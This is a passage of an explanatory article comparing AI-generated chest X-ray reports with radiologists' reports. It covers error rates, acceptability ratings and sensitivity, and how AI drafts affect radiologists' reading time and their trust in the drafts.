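They graded errors with RADPEER, a scale that American radiologists use to check one another's work. The table gives the share of ratings with the worst RADPEER grade, a clinically significant miss that the rater considered unacceptable. It also gives the share of reports the raters would accept with at most minor changes, and the share whose language they rated good or excellent.

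| Report by | Unacceptable significant miss | Acceptable with minor changes or none | Clear language | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 10 |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 78.1% | 5 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 69.7% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 78.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 88.4% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 88.0% | 32 |

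Of the five programs, MedVersa and Lingshu wrote the clearest reports but also made the most serious errors. Lingshu's reports read better than the radiologists' but were about three times as likely to contain an unacceptable miss. Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces, including a large one in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. MedGemma described that pneumothorax but then listed mass, infection, fluid and consolidation as possible explanations for lung that had collapsed under the pressure of the air.

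Across the five programs, the rank correlation between clear language and few serious errors is −0.6. Five programs are too few to establish a negative relationship, and AIRead did well on both. But the ratings are direct evidence that clearly written reports can still contain serious errors.

The raters often disagreed about clarity. One consistently gave MedGemma's long lists low marks, but radiologists used to longer reports might rate them higher. The raters also recorded statements that no single X-ray could support, such as a measurement or a comparison with an earlier image. These occurred in 17.4% of the ratings for MAIRA-2, 12.3% for MedVersa and 11.0% for Lingshu, but only 0.3% for AIRead.

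AIRead's lead over the radiologists calls for some caution. Soombit.ai is one of the affiliations on the paper. Residents wrote about three-quarters of the radiologists' reports, and specialists wrote the rest during a national doctors' strike that left them overworked. But some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finishing their X-ray report, which would have helped them.

An earlier study found less difference between programs and people. Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, had emergency physicians rate reports on 500 X-rays. The physicians rated the program's reports about the same as the hospital radiologists' for accuracy and text quality. They rated the program's text quality higher than that of reports by teleradiologists, who read images remotely.

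### Would a radiologist sign the draft?

Whether radiologists call a draft "acceptable" depends a lot on how much editing the question allows. A study in *Radiology* by Hwang and colleagues included X-rays from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and an outpatient dataset. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the study tested KARA-CXR, a program trained on 8.8 million reports from South Korea and the United States. Seven chest radiologists judged its reports directly instead of scoring them against a reference.

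The comparison with radiologists' own reports covers only the three settings outside intensive care, as ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) explains:

| Measure | KARA-CXR | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with minor changes or none | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable without changes | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities that need follow-up | 81.2% | 59.4% |
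| Specificity | 81.0% | 93.6% |

The program matches the radiologists when minor changes are allowed but falls nine points behind when they are not. It also finds more disease than they do and raises more false alarms. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had an abnormality that needed follow-up, the program would catch 162 of them and the radiologists 119. The program would also raise 152 false alarms, compared with 51 for the radiologists. In the study's survey, most radiologists said the program's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace theirs.

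An average can also hide the worst reports. *CXR-LLaVA* gives radiologists' ratings of 150 reports that the program of that name wrote for X-rays in the IU X-ray dataset. The radiologists would have accepted 51.3% of them without changes, close to the 54.0% for the original reports, but they rejected 22.0% of the program's reports outright, compared with 12.0% of the originals. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reviews a larger study, with 8,580 ratings for each type of report, in which raters accepted 70.5% of the generated reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports.

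Tanno and colleagues asked 16 radiologists in India whether they preferred reports by the program Flamingo-CXR or the original reports, for 304 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from Indian hospitals. Two radiologists judged each case without knowing which report the program had written. In both collections, at least one of the two preferred the program's report in more than 60% of cases.

At least one of the two radiologists chose the program's report in just over 60% of cases, which could mean that the program was slightly better than radiologists or slightly worse. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 75%. If they had always agreed but had no overall preference, it would have been 50%.

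The radiologists also corrected the errors in each report. *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2025), the final version of the study, gives the results for patients outside intensive care:

| Clinically significant errors in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both reports | 24.8% |
| The program's report only | 22.8% |
| The radiologist's report only | 14.0% |
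| Neither report | 38.4% |

In total, 47.6% of the program's reports and 38.8% of the radiologists' contained a significant error. The program did worse, but not by much, and metrics use reports like the radiologists' as the truth. In the earlier version of the study, the program's errors mostly concerned the finding itself or its location, while the radiologists' mostly concerned the finding or its severity.

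### Does a draft help the radiologist who corrects it?

Radiologists and programs make somewhat different mistakes, so a radiologist who edits a program's draft might do better than either alone. Tanno and colleagues tried this with Flamingo-CXR, again using a generous standard: at least one radiologist had to consider the edited draft equal to or better than a report by a radiologist alone. The edited drafts met this standard in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the intensive-care cases.

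Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI-generated draft reports. The drafts cut the average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and the scores for agreement and report quality went up.

A radiologist may trust a well-written draft and overlook its errors. In the same experiment, radiologists' sensitivity for lung opacity was higher with the drafts than without them (51.3% against 28.8%), but their sensitivity for lung nodules was lower (80% against 86.7%), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*. Report generators often miss nodules, so some readers may have relied on a draft that didn't mention one. The difference in nodule sensitivity is small, though, and could have other causes.

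In a similar experiment by Hong and colleagues with 756 X-rays and five radiologists, the drafts saved about a quarter of the reading time, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). As the experiment went on, the radiologists approved more and more drafts unchanged. Hong and colleagues attribute this to growing confidence and call for research on how it affects diagnosis, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Unless the later X-rays were easier than the earlier ones, the radiologists came to trust the drafts more without the drafts getting better.

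Results from everyday use are more reassuring. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* followed radiologists in a system of 12 American hospitals from November 2023 to April 2024. Other radiologists rated a sample of the finished reports without knowing which had started as an AI draft. Radiologists who used the drafts finished reports faster, and the clinical quality stayed the same, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025). However, rare, serious misses could increase without noticeably changing the average quality across many ordinary X-rays.

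All of these studies used whatever drafts the program produced. A more direct test would plant known errors in fluent drafts and count how many the radiologists left in. The check of 100 ARIVE reports suggests they might miss some, since the radiologist found errors in three more reports on the second reading.

Radiologists remain cautious about AI drafting tools. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, a position statement by Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, reports a survey of Korean chest radiologists. Twenty of them tried KARA-CXR and AIRead on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals, in six clinical settings. According to a blog post by jryoungw, *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, the panel reached a favourable consensus only for health screening, where most people are healthy, and not for emergency rooms, wards or intensive care. For screening, it considered the tools reliable, and appropriate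 in hospitals with radiologists as long as a radiologist validates every report.
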